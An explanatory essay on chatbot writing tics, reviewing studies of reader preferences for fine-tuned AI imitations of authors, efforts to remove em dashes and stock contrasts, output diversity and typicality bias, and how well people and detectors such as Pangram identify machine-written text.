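*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) compares human and AI imitations of 50 acclaimed authors, including Han Kang, Salman Rushdie and Margaret Atwood. Twenty-eight writers trained in American creative-writing programs wrote excerpts of up to 450 words in a given author's voice, following detailed instructions about content. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro did the same task from the same instructions, with some examples in the prompt.

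The team also fine-tuned GPT-4o for 30 of the authors, training a separate version on each author's complete works.

Readers saw pairs of excerpts, one human and one machine, in random order. They had to choose which was better written and which was closer to the author's style. The readers were the 28 writers, who never judged their own work, and 516 college-educated general readers recruited online. Together they made 10,920 judgments.

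The results are odds ratios. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen. If readers choose the machine's excerpt 58% of the time, its odds of winning are 0.58 ÷ 0.42, or 1.38. The human excerpt's odds are 0.42 ÷ 0.58, or 0.72. The odds ratio divides one by the other:

odds ratio = odds that the machine's excerpt wins ÷ odds that the human excerpt wins

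In this example the ratio is about 1.9. A ratio of 1 means no preference, and a ratio below 1 means a preference for the human writers. The measure can make a preference look larger than it is, since 1.9 sounds like two to one but means a 58 to 42 split.

| Readers and question | Prompted models | Fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Trained writers, quality | 0.13 (27%) | 1.87 (58%) |
| Trained writers, closeness to the author's style | 0.16 (29%) | 8.16 (74%) |
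| General readers, quality | 1.82 (57%) | 5.42 (70%) |
| General readers, closeness to the author's style | 1.06 (51%) | 16.65 (80%) |

The percentages are how often the machine's excerpt won. Chakrabarty and colleagues report those for the fine-tuned model, and the formula gives approximate percentages for the prompted models.

Trained writers chose the prompted models' prose only about a quarter of the time. After fine-tuning, they chose the machine's prose more often than the human writers', but the majority was modest and uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio was 1.16 to 3.02, or about 52% to 63% of choices. With both groups of readers combined, fine-tuning increased how often they preferred the machine's prose for quality for 24 of the 30 authors. The change ranged from a loss of 14 percentage points to a gain of 46.

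The trained writers disliked the prompted models' prose, but general readers preferred it from the start, clichés included. General readers also hardly agreed with one another about the quality of the prompted excerpts. Their agreement was 0.08 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, compared with 0.41 for the trained writers. When a developer asks which answer reads better, ordinary users may therefore choose a different one than an editor would. If the people who rate answers for AI companies have tastes closer to the general readers', their ratings may be part of how the tics arise.

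In a follow-up paper, *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026) had 28 expert judges and 131 lay judges explain each choice in a few sentences. Lay judges mostly mentioned flow, organization and clarity, and often called the winning text "easier to follow". The experts wrote about narrative voice, the characters' inner lives, imagery and syntax, and whether these served the meaning. The experts preferred the human text in 82.7% of cases when the models were only prompted, and the machine's text in 62% of cases after fine-tuning. The 82.7% majority is larger than the 2025 odds ratio implies, so the size of the preference is less certain than its direction.

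Chakrabarty and Dhillon also interviewed 21 of the writers after telling them that they had preferred machine-written excerpts. Many no longer trusted their ability to tell good machine writing from human writing. Some began to see the value of writing in the process and intention behind it. The writers still cared where a text came from and wanted publishers to require disclosure of AI use.

### How much of the change was due to the tics

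Fine-tuning also reduced the share of excerpts that the detector Pangram identified as machine-written, from 97% for the prompted models to 3% for the fine-tuned model. So a language model can write prose that a detector doesn't recognize and that trained writers like better, which is what supporters of removal hope for.

Readers may have liked the prose better for reasons other than the loss of its tics. Chakrabarty and colleagues looked for a connection between detection scores and quality in the trained writers' judgments of the prompted models. Excerpts with higher detection scores lost more often, and the odds of winning on quality fell by a factor of about 7.5 with a full-point increase on the detector's scale.

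They then ran a mediation analysis to estimate how much of the link between a high detection score and a lost comparison passed through measurable stylistic features. The estimate was 16.4%, mainly through the density of clichés. After fine-tuning it was 1.3%, which the team could not distinguish from zero.

According to the paper's abstract, the reversal occurred because fine-tuning eliminated stylistic quirks such as clichés, but the figures support a weaker claim. Even before fine-tuning, the measured features did not account for almost 84% of the link. Other tics may explain some of that, but so could flat characters or a voice that doesn't suit the author. The measured features' share fell to 1.3% after fine-tuning, but this adds little evidence because there was hardly any link left to explain. Nearly every excerpt then had a low detection score, and the trained writers no longer penalized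 the higher scores much.

The general readers' choices also point to other causes. With fine-tuning, the machine's share of wins on quality rose from about 57% to 70%, even though these readers did not penalize text that the detector recognized, with or without fine-tuning. If fine-tuning had only removed recognizable habits, their preferences should have stayed about the same. Part of the rise could come from comparing different sets of models and authors, since the fine-tuned results cover only GPT-4o and 30 authors. But a model trained on everything an author has published also learns that author's rhythm, subjects and ways of building a scene, and readers may have liked those.

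Another possibility is that the trained writers recognized the chatbot style and marked it down for that reason. The test was blind, but a judge who has read a lot of ChatGPT prose can guess which texts a model wrote. If the writers did this, removing the tics would raise a text's ratings without improving it for readers who don't know the style.

The experiment used models from 2024, and Druck found that the word choice of newer Claude models has moved closer to people's. Trained writers might therefore object less to a current model's default prose. The experiment also covers only short literary excerpts, and readers want different things from practical writing, such as an explanation of a lease.

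### Claude without em dashes

Fine-tuning on a novelist's books changes almost everything about a model's prose. Anthropic's recent models are closer to a test of removing a single tic, although other features of their prose changed too.

AA-PersonalityBench, a benchmark from the AI testing company Artificial Analysis, compares how models communicate by default by giving them the same 900 English prompts without a system prompt. *Claude戒掉了99%的破折号，人类却开始染上“AI 味”* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site 爱范儿, reports the results for Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026. Fable 5.1 used 6.4 em dashes per answer on average, while Fable 5.2 used about one per 20 answers, a fall of 99%. Fable 5.2's answers were also 43% shorter, but that explains very little of the fall, since the rate per word also dropped by nearly 99%.

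When the benchmark compared the two versions for natural expression, Fable 5.2 had an estimated 25% chance of being the more natural one. 爱范儿 doesn't say who or what made these judgments, and the number means something different if the judge was another language model. It also can't show that losing the dashes made Claude sound less natural, because much else had changed:

| Trait | Fable 5.1, percentile | Fable 5.2, percentile |
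|---|---|---|
| Gives the answer first | 36 | 86 |
| Direct expression | 60 | 86 |
| Informativeness | 96 | 47 |
| Information density | 100 | 55 |

Short answers that start with the conclusion and leave out detail may seem abrupt to a reader, whatever their punctuation. The result does show that a model can lose nearly all of its best-known tic without sounding more natural overall.

Anthropic describes the same model as an improvement. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the company's statement that testers found it communicates "more clearly" than earlier Fable models. Fable 5.2 seems to have become clearer while sounding less like a person. An answer that begins with the conclusion is easy to use, even if a person would have phrased it more warmly.

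In some measurements, fewer tics count as better writing by definition. Arena, a site where users compare chatbots, counted 12 features of Claude's writing in August and September 2026. Between Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, 10 of the 12 moved in the direction Arena counts as better, according to IT之家's *AI写作特征减少* (2026), a Chinese news report on the results. Em dashes fell from 15.2 to 0.8 per 1,000 words and semicolons from 6.10 to 1.64. The average sentence shrank from 12.1 words to 10.0, while the average answer grew from 453 words to 481.

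These figures describe the new style well, but they don't include anyone's opinion of it. A semicolon is not a fault, and an average of ten words per sentence may suit instructions better than an argument.

### Turning down "not X, but Y"

*Artificial Epanorthosis*, Federico Boggia's July 2026 preprint tracing the stock contrast to classical rhetoric, proposes that models use the figure about as often as people do in the same genre, rather than eliminate it. Boggia counted "not X, but Y" and its close relatives in human texts and in texts by three Claude models of different sizes, which were prompted without any mention of the figure.

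| Genre | Human writers, uses per 10,000 words | Claude models, uses per 10,000 words | Usage ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encyclopedia articles | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| Journalism | 2.4 | 2.0 | 0.9 |
| Academic abstracts | 3.6 | 7.8 | 2.2 |
| Fiction | 7.5 | 4.1 | 0.5 |
| Informal questions and answers | 8.2 | 1.3 | 0.2 |
| Argumentative essays | 17.2 | 22.0 | 1.3 |
| Speeches | 14.9 | 33.5 | 2.2 |

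In speeches, the models used the contrast about twice as often as people did, and in informal answers about a fifth as often. Only these two differences were statistically significant at the usual threshold, and neither would be after correcting for the seven tests run. The human speeches include some by Lincoln and Jefferson, so part of the gap in speeches may reflect changes in oratory since their time. Of the three models, the smallest, Haiku, used the contrast about as often as the human speakers, while Opus used it three times as often.

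The apparent underuse is doubtful for another reason. Boggia tested an Italian version of the counting program against texts that two people had labelled by hand. In machine-written passages, 82% of its matches were genuine corrections, but in human ones only 17% were, because people mostly use the same words for ordinary contrasts. Nobody tested the English version this way. If it had the same error rates, the models' ratio would be nearly 11 in speeches and would rise from 0.2 to about 0.8 in informal answers. The Italian figures come from a small sample and may not apply to English, but errors of this size could almost eliminate the apparent underuse.

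Boggia then tried five ways to reduce the figure in Italian, where the models used it even more.

| Remedy | Uses per 10,000 words, before and after | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| A one-line instruction in the prompt | 56.9 → 17.2 (essays) | Almost none, but the effect varies by model |
| Writing six drafts and keeping the one with the fewest contrasts | 59.9 → 20.9 | Six times as much text to generate |
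| A second pass that rewrites the draft | 59.9 → 0 | Extra processing, and no contrasts left |
| Preference training (DPO) | 60.3 → 68.9 | Training, for a worse result |
| Fine-tuning on plain answers | 75.4 → 1.7 | Training, and almost no contrasts left |

The starting rates differ because the tests used different prompts and models, so the table can't rank the remedies precisely.

Preference training taught the model to rank the plainer answer in each training pair higher, but the model did not write more plainly when it answered new prompts. Good scores on the training pairs are therefore not evidence that the prose has changed. The experiment used only 570 pairs, far fewer than a developer would use, so it doesn't rule out removing a tic through preference training.

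The one-line instruction worked better, but none of the models came near the human rate of about 12 contrasts per 10,000 words, which comes from Boggia's sample of Italian essays by a single author. The two larger Claude models stopped using the contrast altogether, while Haiku only halved its rate. Averaging them gives 17.2, which is misleadingly close to the human rate. If the three models wrote similar amounts, Haiku still used the contrast about four times as often as the human author.

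Boggia got finer control by fine-tuning an adapter, a small set of extra weights that a developer can attach to a model and turn up or down. At three-quarters strength, the model used the contrast 12.3 times per 10,000 words in essays, almost exactly the human rate, but never used it in speeches, where people use it about 14 times. At one-quarter strength, the contrast became more common in promotional copy, rising from 68.5 to 96.0. One setting can't suit every genre, though each figure comes from only two prompts, with six answers to each.

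The study's largest gap is that Boggia measured only how often the figure appeared. The fine-tuned model's answers looked coherent on informal inspection, but nobody tested whether readers preferred them or whether they kept the original meaning, even though Boggia identifies loss of content as the main risk of this method. The results show that a developer can reduce one tic with little effort, and that most of the low-effort methods tend to remove useful contrasts along with the empty ones.

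### Better prose or a missing symptom

One of Boggia's examples shows the difference between improving a sentence and deleting its tic. The original is "I am not a consultant. I am an architect of change." Cutting the first half removes the stock contrast but leaves "I am an architect of change", which is just as empty. Boggia's version, "I work as a consultant, with a focus on organisational change", is better because it tells the reader what the person does. The original left that out, and the contrast made the omission harder to notice.

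Similarly, a writer who uses a cliché has usually not found a more exact image, so replacing the cliché well means thinking again about what the sentence describes. That may be why cliché density mattered more to the trained writers than any other feature. A model that only learns to avoid a list of clichés can choose the next most familiar phrase instead.

Removing a contrast can make a sentence worse if the contrast prevents a likely mistake. For example, a city's website might say that a fee "covers the application, not the licence". A model instructed to avoid "not X, but Y" could write only that the fee covers the application, and some applicants would then expect a licence for their money.

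A simple way to judge whether removing a tic improves the writing is to imagine a reader who has never used a chatbot. That reader would be glad to lose padding, vague metaphors and contrasts with claims nobody made, but would hardly notice if commas replaced the em dashes. People who know chatbots may find an answer without em dashes less irritating, which is a real benefit, but it comes from what they associate with the dash.

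An experiment could separate these effects by changing one feature at a time in otherwise identical answers. Trained and general readers would compare the versions blind, and someone would check that the edits had not removed any facts. The experiment should also record how familiar readers are with chatbots, since a preference found only among heavy users would suggest that they were reacting to the text's source. Neither the fine-tuning experiment nor the comparison of Claude models isolates a single tic, and Boggia's study did not ask readers to judge the text.

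Until someone runs such a test, the quality argument for removal is strongest for habits that waste words or hide a lack of content, provided the model replaces them with something more exact. The argument is weak for the em dash, because removing it does little to improve the prose. A developer who removes it mainly spares readers an irritation, and loses a clue to the text's origin.

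## Whether removing tics makes a model's output more varied

Removing a chatbot's tics would probably make its wording more varied, as supporters of removal expect. But much of the sameness that researchers have measured is in the ideas, and a model can repeat an idea in different words.

### Measuring variety

The simplest measure of variety is the share of word sequences that are distinct. The sentences "The keeper lit the lamp" and "The keeper lit the fire" contain eight pairs of neighbouring words, five of them distinct, so the score is 5/8, or about 0.63. Researchers usually count longer sequences as well and correct for the length of the text.

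Another measure compares meanings. An embedding model turns each text into a vector, a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings have vectors pointing in similar directions. The similarity of texts *a* and *b* is the cosine of the angle between their vectors:

similarity(*a*, *b*) = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| × |*b*|)

Identical texts score 1, and texts with nothing in common score close to 0. The variety score is one minus the average similarity of all the pairs.

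Researchers can apply either measure to many answers to one prompt, or to single answers to many prompts. A chatbot that tells the same lighthouse story to everyone who asks for a story has little variety for that prompt. If it also writes "a testament to" in cover letters and recipes, it has less variety across prompts. Tics mainly cause sameness across prompts, because they appear whatever the topic.

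Suppose 100 people ask a model for a lighthouse story, and in every story a lonely keeper finds a letter from his dead wife and relights the lamp. The developer then trains out every known tic. One story now ends "The keeper lit the lamp" and another ends "An old man set the beacon burning". These two sentences share no word pair, so they score a perfect 1 on the first measure, even though all 100 stories still have the same plot.

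### Early evidence about RLHF

In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (2023), Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues compared the stages of post-training. They trained a small Meta model to summarize Reddit posts, first with supervised fine-tuning alone and then with RLHF added. Each version wrote 16 summaries of each of 500 posts.

The RLHF model's summaries of the same post were much more alike, in both wording and meaning. In a comparison of one summary per post, the RLHF model's output was only slightly less varied. A third measure, based on how often sentences from different summaries contradict or imply each other, showed no meaningful difference.

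This pattern suggests that tics were not the main cause of the loss of variety. A tic that appears everywhere should also make summaries of different posts more alike, but most of the loss was among summaries of the same post. The RLHF model seems to have converged on one way of summarizing each post.

RLHF also improved the summaries, as judged by GPT-4 in place of humans. Kirk and colleagues tried to recover the variety by raising the penalty for moving away from the fine-tuned model. By the formula given earlier, this should have brought variety back toward that model's level, but both quality and the variety among summaries of a single post fell.

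The result may not hold for chatbots in general. The team saw no meaningful differences in initial tests of general instruction-following models, perhaps because the measures suit short texts and the models' answers were long.

Padmakumar and He (2023), in *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?*, tested whether people's essays become less varied when they write with a model. They had 38 writers produce 300 short argumentative essays on ten topics. In each session, a writer wrote one essay alone, one with the base model GPT-3 and one with InstructGPT, a model trained on human feedback. The writers accepted about 70% of each model's suggestions, and the models contributed about a third of the text in the essays written with them.

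| | Alone | With GPT-3 | With InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average similarity of the essays' key points | 0.154 | 0.158 | 0.166 |
| Distinct five-word sequences | 99.1% | 98.8% | 97.7% |
| Distinct key points | 94.1% | 92.7% | 87.7% |

The figures in the last row depend on how alike two points must be to count as the same, but InstructGPT's was the lowest at every setting. The differences are small. The sentences that people wrote themselves were as varied as before, so the loss of variety came mainly from InstructGPT's contributions. The arguments became more alike as well as the phrases, so removing InstructGPT's recurring phrases would have solved only part of the problem.

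More recent work attributes the loss of variety more to preference training than to instruction tuning. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that supervised fine-tuning does not always cause mode collapse, in which a model settles on a few answers. Some models start out more varied than the examples they should match, and fine-tuning can bring a model's variety closer to that of the examples whether it starts too high or too low. The paper also notes earlier evidence that preference training reduces variety.

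### The "Artificial Hivemind"

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) made the best-known claim that different chatbots have the same ideas. They collected about 26,000 open-ended prompts from real conversations and tested more than 70 models on 100 of them, with 50 answers per prompt. Answers from the same model to the same prompt had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Between different models, the average similarity ranged from 0.71 to 0.82.

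Two of Alibaba's Qwen models answered a request for a self-help motto with exactly the same line, "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself". When 25 models wrote metaphors about time, most compared it to a river.

In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) argue that these scores exaggerate the sameness. The original paper compared them only with scores for answers to unrelated prompts, which have a similarity of about 0.11. But any two sensible answers to the same prompt share a topic and much of their vocabulary. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues found a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72 even between pairs that answered the same prompt with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief.

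Some convergence remained. Between 20% and 32% of these different-idea pairs scored above 0.8. In the original study, 61% of same-prompt pairs did, even under a setting meant to increase variety.

Neither team knows how varied people's answers would be. "Time is a river" is an ancient metaphor, and human writers might choose it often too. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers to three prompts but suspected that most submissions came from chatbots.

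The critics also labelled what each metaphor compared time to, which avoids the problems of similarity scores. Of 750 new answers from 15 models, 80.5% compared time to a river. Jiang and colleagues had described a second cluster around a weaver, but weaving appeared in only 3.3% of the answers they shared with the critics. The models produced other metaphors, but rarely.

In the critique, answers to different prompts had a similarity of 0.111 when they came from one model and 0.109 when they came from different models. A model's own style therefore adds almost nothing to the score when the topics differ. The many habits that chatbots share can't add much either, because the total is only 0.11. A developer could probably remove many tics without changing this measure of variety across prompts. It is unknown whether style matters more among answers on one topic.

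The critics also tried asking models for fresher writing. One prompt told them to write as a poet who avoids clichés, and another told them to work out what most language models would write and choose something else. Both made the answers more varied by similarity scores. Among answers with an identifiable idea, the share using the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35%.

However, the effective number of ideas (the number of equally common ideas that would give the same spread) rose only from 3.3 to about 4, a change that was not statistically significant. The share of answers with no identifiable idea roughly doubled, from 20% to between 39% and 45%, which makes the count harder to interpret. An instruction against clichés can therefore make answers look more varied without clearly adding ideas.

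### Typicality bias

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, attribute the narrowing to a preference for the familiar. Psychologists have found that people tend to like what they have seen before and can process easily. If raters favour typical answers for this reason, preference training will make a model more conventional even if the reward model learns the raters' choices perfectly.

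To test this, the team took 6,874 pairs of answers from a public collection of ratings. The answers in each pair responded to the same prompt and had the same correctness score. Raters tended to give a higher helpfulness score to the answer that a base model assigned a higher probability. This is good evidence that raters prefer more probable answers, but part of that preference may be for quality, since two equally correct answers can differ in clarity and a base model may assign the clearer one a higher probability.

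The team then added this preference to the reward:

r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α log π_ref(y | x)

Here r_true is the answer's real usefulness, and α is the strength of the preference for typical text. With this reward, the best policy from the earlier formula becomes:

π_opt(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x)^γ × exp(r_true(x, y) / β), where γ = 1 + α/β

Any positive α makes the exponent γ greater than 1. Among equally useful answers, this raises the share of common ones and lowers the share of rare ones.

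Suppose a base model compares time to a river in 60% of its metaphors for time, a thief in 30% and a weaver in 10%, and all three are equally good. If α and β are both 0.1, then γ is 2, so training squares each probability and rescales the results to add up to one. The river's share rises to 78%, the thief's falls to 20% and the weaver's falls to 2%.

The same example shows why banning a tic may not help. If the developer forbids the river metaphor and the other metaphors keep their relative frequencies, the thief appears in 90% of answers. The model loses its best-known cliché but becomes more repetitive. To increase variety, the developer has to make the probabilities more even, not just remove the largest one.

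Zhang and colleagues propose a remedy that needs no training. The user asks for five answers, such as five jokes about coffee, with a probability for each. This should produce a range closer to the base model's, whereas asking for one joke tends to produce the most typical one. The table gives average variety scores out of 100 across the models tested.

| Request | Poems | Stories | Jokes |
|---|---|---|---|
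| One answer at a time | 11.4 | 22.2 | 30.0 |
| Five answers | 18.3 | 29.6 | 58.8 |
| Five answers with probabilities | 21.9 | 34.7 | 62.5 |

*Verbalized Sampling* reports that asking a model for several responses at once, with a probability for each, made its output 1.6 to 2.1 times as varied and recovered 66.8% of the base model's diversity. Human raters also found the texts more varied. For jokes, though, nearly all of the gain came from asking for five at once. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) likewise found that adding probabilities worked about as well as just asking for all the answers together, or worse.

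The basic method somewhat lowered quality, as scored by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, though less in larger models. Versions that asked the model to reason first, or to give its answers over several turns, improved quality in the larger models. So post-training had made the less common answers rarer, but users could still get many of them with the right prompt.

### What happens to people's own writing

Most people ask a chatbot for one draft or one set of corrections, so they get its most typical answer. To study how this affects people's writing, Abdulhai, White and colleagues asked 100 people to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness, and gave 55 of them a chatbot to use as they liked (*How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, 2026). Essays that took no side were nearly 70% more common among heavy users of the chatbot. Heavy users also more often felt that their essay was less creative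 and not in their own voice.

The researchers randomly assigned access to the chatbot, but participants decided how much to use it. People with weak opinions may have been more willing to let it write for them, so the chatbot may not have caused all of the added neutrality.

The team's second experiment avoids this problem. It used 86 student essays about self-driving cars, written in 2021, with an expert's comments on each. The students had revised their drafts, and the team asked three commercial models to revise the same drafts using the same comments. The students' changes were small and went in different directions. All three models changed the essays more and moved them in the same direction, even when told to make minimal edits.

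One student wrote that America was perhaps not ready for self-driving cars "since the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons". Claude Haiku, asked only to correct the grammar, changed the reason to "since the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits" but kept the conclusion, so the argument no longer made sense. The new sentence contains no well-known tic, so a developer searching for tics would not have found the problem.

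This seems to conflict with the analysis of 880,000 texts mentioned earlier, in which models left the overall meaning unchanged. Both results may hold, because an edit can change an essay's position while keeping its topic and most of its points. Abdulhai and colleagues also measured the common direction with embeddings, which can reflect style as well as meaning, so part of the shift may be stylistic.

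Writing had started to become more uniform before chatbots. Utami and Sasano (2026), in *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?*, trained classifiers to guess an author's native language from the English abstract of a research paper. They used eight groups, counting British and American English separately, so random guesses would be right 12.5% of the time.

| Period | Accuracy, Qwen3 classifier | Accuracy, Gemma 3 classifier |
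|---|---|---|
| Up to 2015 | 72.8% | 71.8% |
| 2023 to 2025 | 63.3% | 59.0% |

Most of the decline came before 2023, as machine translation was improving. The drop after that was not statistically significant for either classifier. The authors' native languages were also estimated from names and affiliations. But when Utami and Sasano had recent language models rewrite abstracts, accuracy fell more than it had between the periods. Heavier use of chatbots could therefore make academic English more uniform.

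Not everyone would regret this change, since some of the traces are missing articles and unusual word order, which a copy editor would also correct. But British English also became harder to distinguish from American English, and British spelling and phrasing are not mistakes. Removing "delve" from a model's vocabulary would not stop it from replacing British usage with American.

### Training for variety

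Some developers design training methods to increase variety directly. In the formula for typicality bias, a bonus for rare answers could cancel the preference for common ones. If the two were equally strong, γ would return to 1, and equally good answers would keep the shares they had in the base model. A larger bonus would reward answers for being strange, so these methods also need a check on quality.

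The survey *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes DivPO, a method that makes this check when selecting training examples, keeping answers that are rare but still of high quality. In the metaphor example, a good comparison of time to a weaver would be more useful for training than another good comparison to a river, while a meaningless comparison would not qualify. The survey also describes CRPO, which rewards novelty and surprise alongside usefulness.

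*The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* (Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani, 2025) cites a form of RLHF by Slocum and colleagues that is designed to keep more variety in wording and meaning without sacrificing quality. This suggests that the trade-off in the summarization experiment is avoidable. But Sourati and colleagues doubt that such methods restore the variety among people that comes from their different cultures and experiences. For example, a model could produce ten different plots and still leave out most of the plots human writers would think of.

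Quality scores can also reduce variety. Jiang and colleagues collected 25 human ratings for each of 750 answers. Reward models' scores matched these ratings less closely when the answers were of similar quality. If a reward model gives one of two equally good answers a higher score, training will favour that answer for no good reason. Better reward models would therefore help, though typicality bias could remain in the human ratings.

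Increasing variety is a good reason to make an overused phrase less common, especially one that appears whatever the topic. It is a weaker reason to ban the phrase, since another may become overused in its place. Reducing repetition in plots, arguments and conclusions requires training that rewards a range of good answers, or products that ask the model for several answers and choose among them.

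More varied output would be harder for people to recognize as machine writing by its style. They learn a chatbot's habits by seeing them repeatedly, and a model with a wider range of phrases, voices and plots would have fewer habits for them to learn. A teacher may now become suspicious when five students submit the same lighthouse story, but wouldn't have that warning if the five plots differed.

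However, more varied word choice would make a watermark easier to detect, because the mark depends on choices between plausible words. Suppose the river, the thief and the weaver are single tokens, and the watermark uses one round with two candidates, as in the earlier example. With shares of 78%, 20% and 2%, the chosen word scores 1 about 58.7% of the time. With the base model's shares of 60%, 30% and 10%, it scores 1 about 63.5% of the time. Chance alone would give 50%, so the excess is about one and a half times as large with the base model's shares.

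## How reliably the tics identify machine writing

The more the tics help readers identify machine writing now, the more readers would lose if developers removed them. Most people are bad at using these clues, but some are very good. Software can match the best readers on some kinds of text and fail on others. Tics are often more useful for estimating how much of a large collection is machine-written than for judging any one text in it.

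### Individual readers

Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, tested readers on 300 nonfiction articles. Half came from American publications such as the *New York Times* and *National Geographic*. For each of these, a language model wrote a counterpart from the same title and subtitle. Readers saw the articles in five batches of 60, labelled each one human or machine, and explained why.

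Four of the readers never used chatbots, or never used them for writing. They judged only the first batch, in which GPT-4o wrote half the articles. They flagged 57% of the machine articles as machine-written, but also about 52% of the human ones, which is little better than chance. Their average confidence was still 4 out of 5.

A fifth reader, who edited chatbot text every day, was almost always right. Russell and colleagues recruited four more people with similar experience, and on the same batch the five caught 93% of the machine articles and wrongly flagged 3% of the human ones. Nobody had trained them or told them which answers were wrong.

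These five then judged all 300 articles. Their majority vote was wrong once, missing an article by OpenAI's o1-pro. It never flagged a human article, but there were only 150 of those, and a true error rate of 2% would still produce no false flags about one time in 20.

Individually, the readers were less reliable. Across the five batches, the average reader caught 87% of the machine articles and wrongly flagged about 5.6% of the human ones. One reader took contractions and slang as signs of human writing and caught only 5 of the 30 ordinary articles by o1-pro. Another wrongly flagged 9 of the 30 human articles in the batch that included Claude's articles.

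Voting helps because readers make different mistakes. If each reader wrongly flags 5.6% of human articles and their errors are unrelated, the chance that at least three of the five flag a given human article is about 10 × 0.056³ × 0.944², or 0.16%. The five readers' explanations show that they tended to look for different things.

| Clue | Share of explanations | Typical sign of a machine |
|---|---|---|
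| Vocabulary | 53% | "Testament", "crucial" |
| Sentence structure | 36% | "Not only … but also", lists of three |
| Grammar and punctuation | 25% | No mistakes, few dashes |
| Originality | 24% | Safe, with no humour or surprises |
| Quotations | 22% | Every speaker sounds like the article |
| Clarity | 20% | Too much explanation |

These readers tended to treat dashes as a sign of a human author, the opposite of what many people now believe. They cited vocabulary in 31% of their explanations for wrongly flagging a human article, usually because the author had used a word such as "delve" or "crucial". The inexperienced readers made cruder mistakes, such as suspecting any fancy word or neutral tone, and they expected people to make fewer grammatical errors than machines.

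The experiment shows that some people can recognize machine writing, but not how many. It had nine readers, all native English speakers, and used professionally edited articles. Liam Dugan, who studies AI-generated text at the University of Pennsylvania, told WHYY that most studies find people "quite bad" at recognizing machine writing on average.

### False accusations

Half the articles in that experiment were machine-written. Where the share is lower, the same error rates produce a larger proportion of false accusations.

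Suppose 10% of 1,000 texts are machine-written, and a reader or a detector catches 95% of those and wrongly flags 5% of human texts. It flags 95 of the 100 machine texts and 45 of the 900 human ones. So 45 of the 140 flagged texts, or about a third, are human. In general:

share of flagged texts that are human = (1 − *m*) × *f* / [*m* × *d* + (1 − *m*) × *f*]

Here *m* is the share of machine texts, *d* is the detection rate and *f* is the false positive rate. With *d* at 95% and *f* at 5%, the result depends heavily on *m*:

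| Machine-written share of all texts | Human share of flagged texts |
|---|---|
| 50% | 5% |
| 10% | 32% |
| 1% | 84% |

If 10% of texts were machine-written, an average member of Russell and colleagues' skilled group, working alone, would be wrong about 37% of the people they accused.

The risk of false suspicion also grows with the number of readers. If ten people read a comment and each has an independent 5% chance of wrongly suspecting that a machine wrote it, the chance that at least one does is about 40%. Someone who posts often, like the Reddit user who was accused roughly a dozen times in five months, faces this risk with every post. Readers who suspect nothing seldom say so.

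Some accusers paste articles into an AI detector and post the result to shame the writer, according to the Reuters Institute. The accused can rarely prove their innocence from the text alone. Sarah Suzuki Harvard, a copywriter quoted in a *Wall Street Journal* story that To Vima republished, complains that people are "demanding proof of something that can't be proven."

Lowering the false positive rate reduces the share of flagged texts that are human far more than catching more machine text does. If the rate in the example fell from 5% to 0.1%, that share would be only about 1%.

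### Software

The best commercial detectors now have false positive rates at least that low on several kinds of text. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, tested four detectors on 1,992 human passages, including news, novels, résumés and reviews, and on machine-written versions of them. The commercial detector Pangram produced almost no false positives or false negatives on medium and long passages. An older open-source detector, trained on GPT-2 output, was close to guessing. According to BFI's summary of the research, also titled *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025), open-source detection misclassified as much as 78% of human text. People who have tried different detectors can therefore reach opposite conclusions about whether detection works.

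Later tests of Pangram found similarly few false positives. Nakajima and Mizuno (2026), in *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, ran it on 5,000 scientific abstracts from before ChatGPT, and it flagged one. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026), Pangram flagged 2 of 20,100 web pages from a control period, while an open detector flagged 1,593 of them. At the abstracts' false positive rate of 0.02%, with the other figures from the example unchanged, about one flagged text in 500 would be written by a human.

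Small tests deserve less weight. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) reports that Pangram and another commercial detector, GPTZero, made no errors on 200 human texts. But a detector that wrongly flags 1% of human texts would still have a 13% chance of making no errors on a sample that size.

The share of machine text that detectors miss depends on what the model was asked to write. Epoch AI, a research group, tested the June 2026 versions of three detectors on passages of about 500 words. The human passages came from 99 authors. Three current models wrote the machine passages on matching topics, once from a short request and once in imitation of a particular author.

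| Type of error | Pangram | GPTZero | Originality.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged human writing | 0% | 0% | 4% |
| Missed machine text from a short request | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| Missed imitations of an author | 10% | 11% | 18% |
| Missed imitations of scientific authors | 25% | 24% | 29% |

Fiction accounted for 16 of Originality.ai's 19 false positives. All three detectors had the most trouble identifying machine-written scientific text, perhaps because the conventions of scientific writing leave an author less room for a personal style.

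Nakajima and Mizuno found much higher miss rates when models rewrote existing abstracts. They had 23 model versions reduce each abstract to its key points and then rewrite it from those points. Pangram labelled 6.5% of GPT-5's rewrites fully human, but 79.8% of those by Muse-Glimmer, an open model from Meta. Across all the models, it missed 45% of rewrites in the health sciences and 27% in the social sciences. So a flag on an abstract is strong evidence of machine writing, but the lack of a flag is only weak evidence that a person wrote it.

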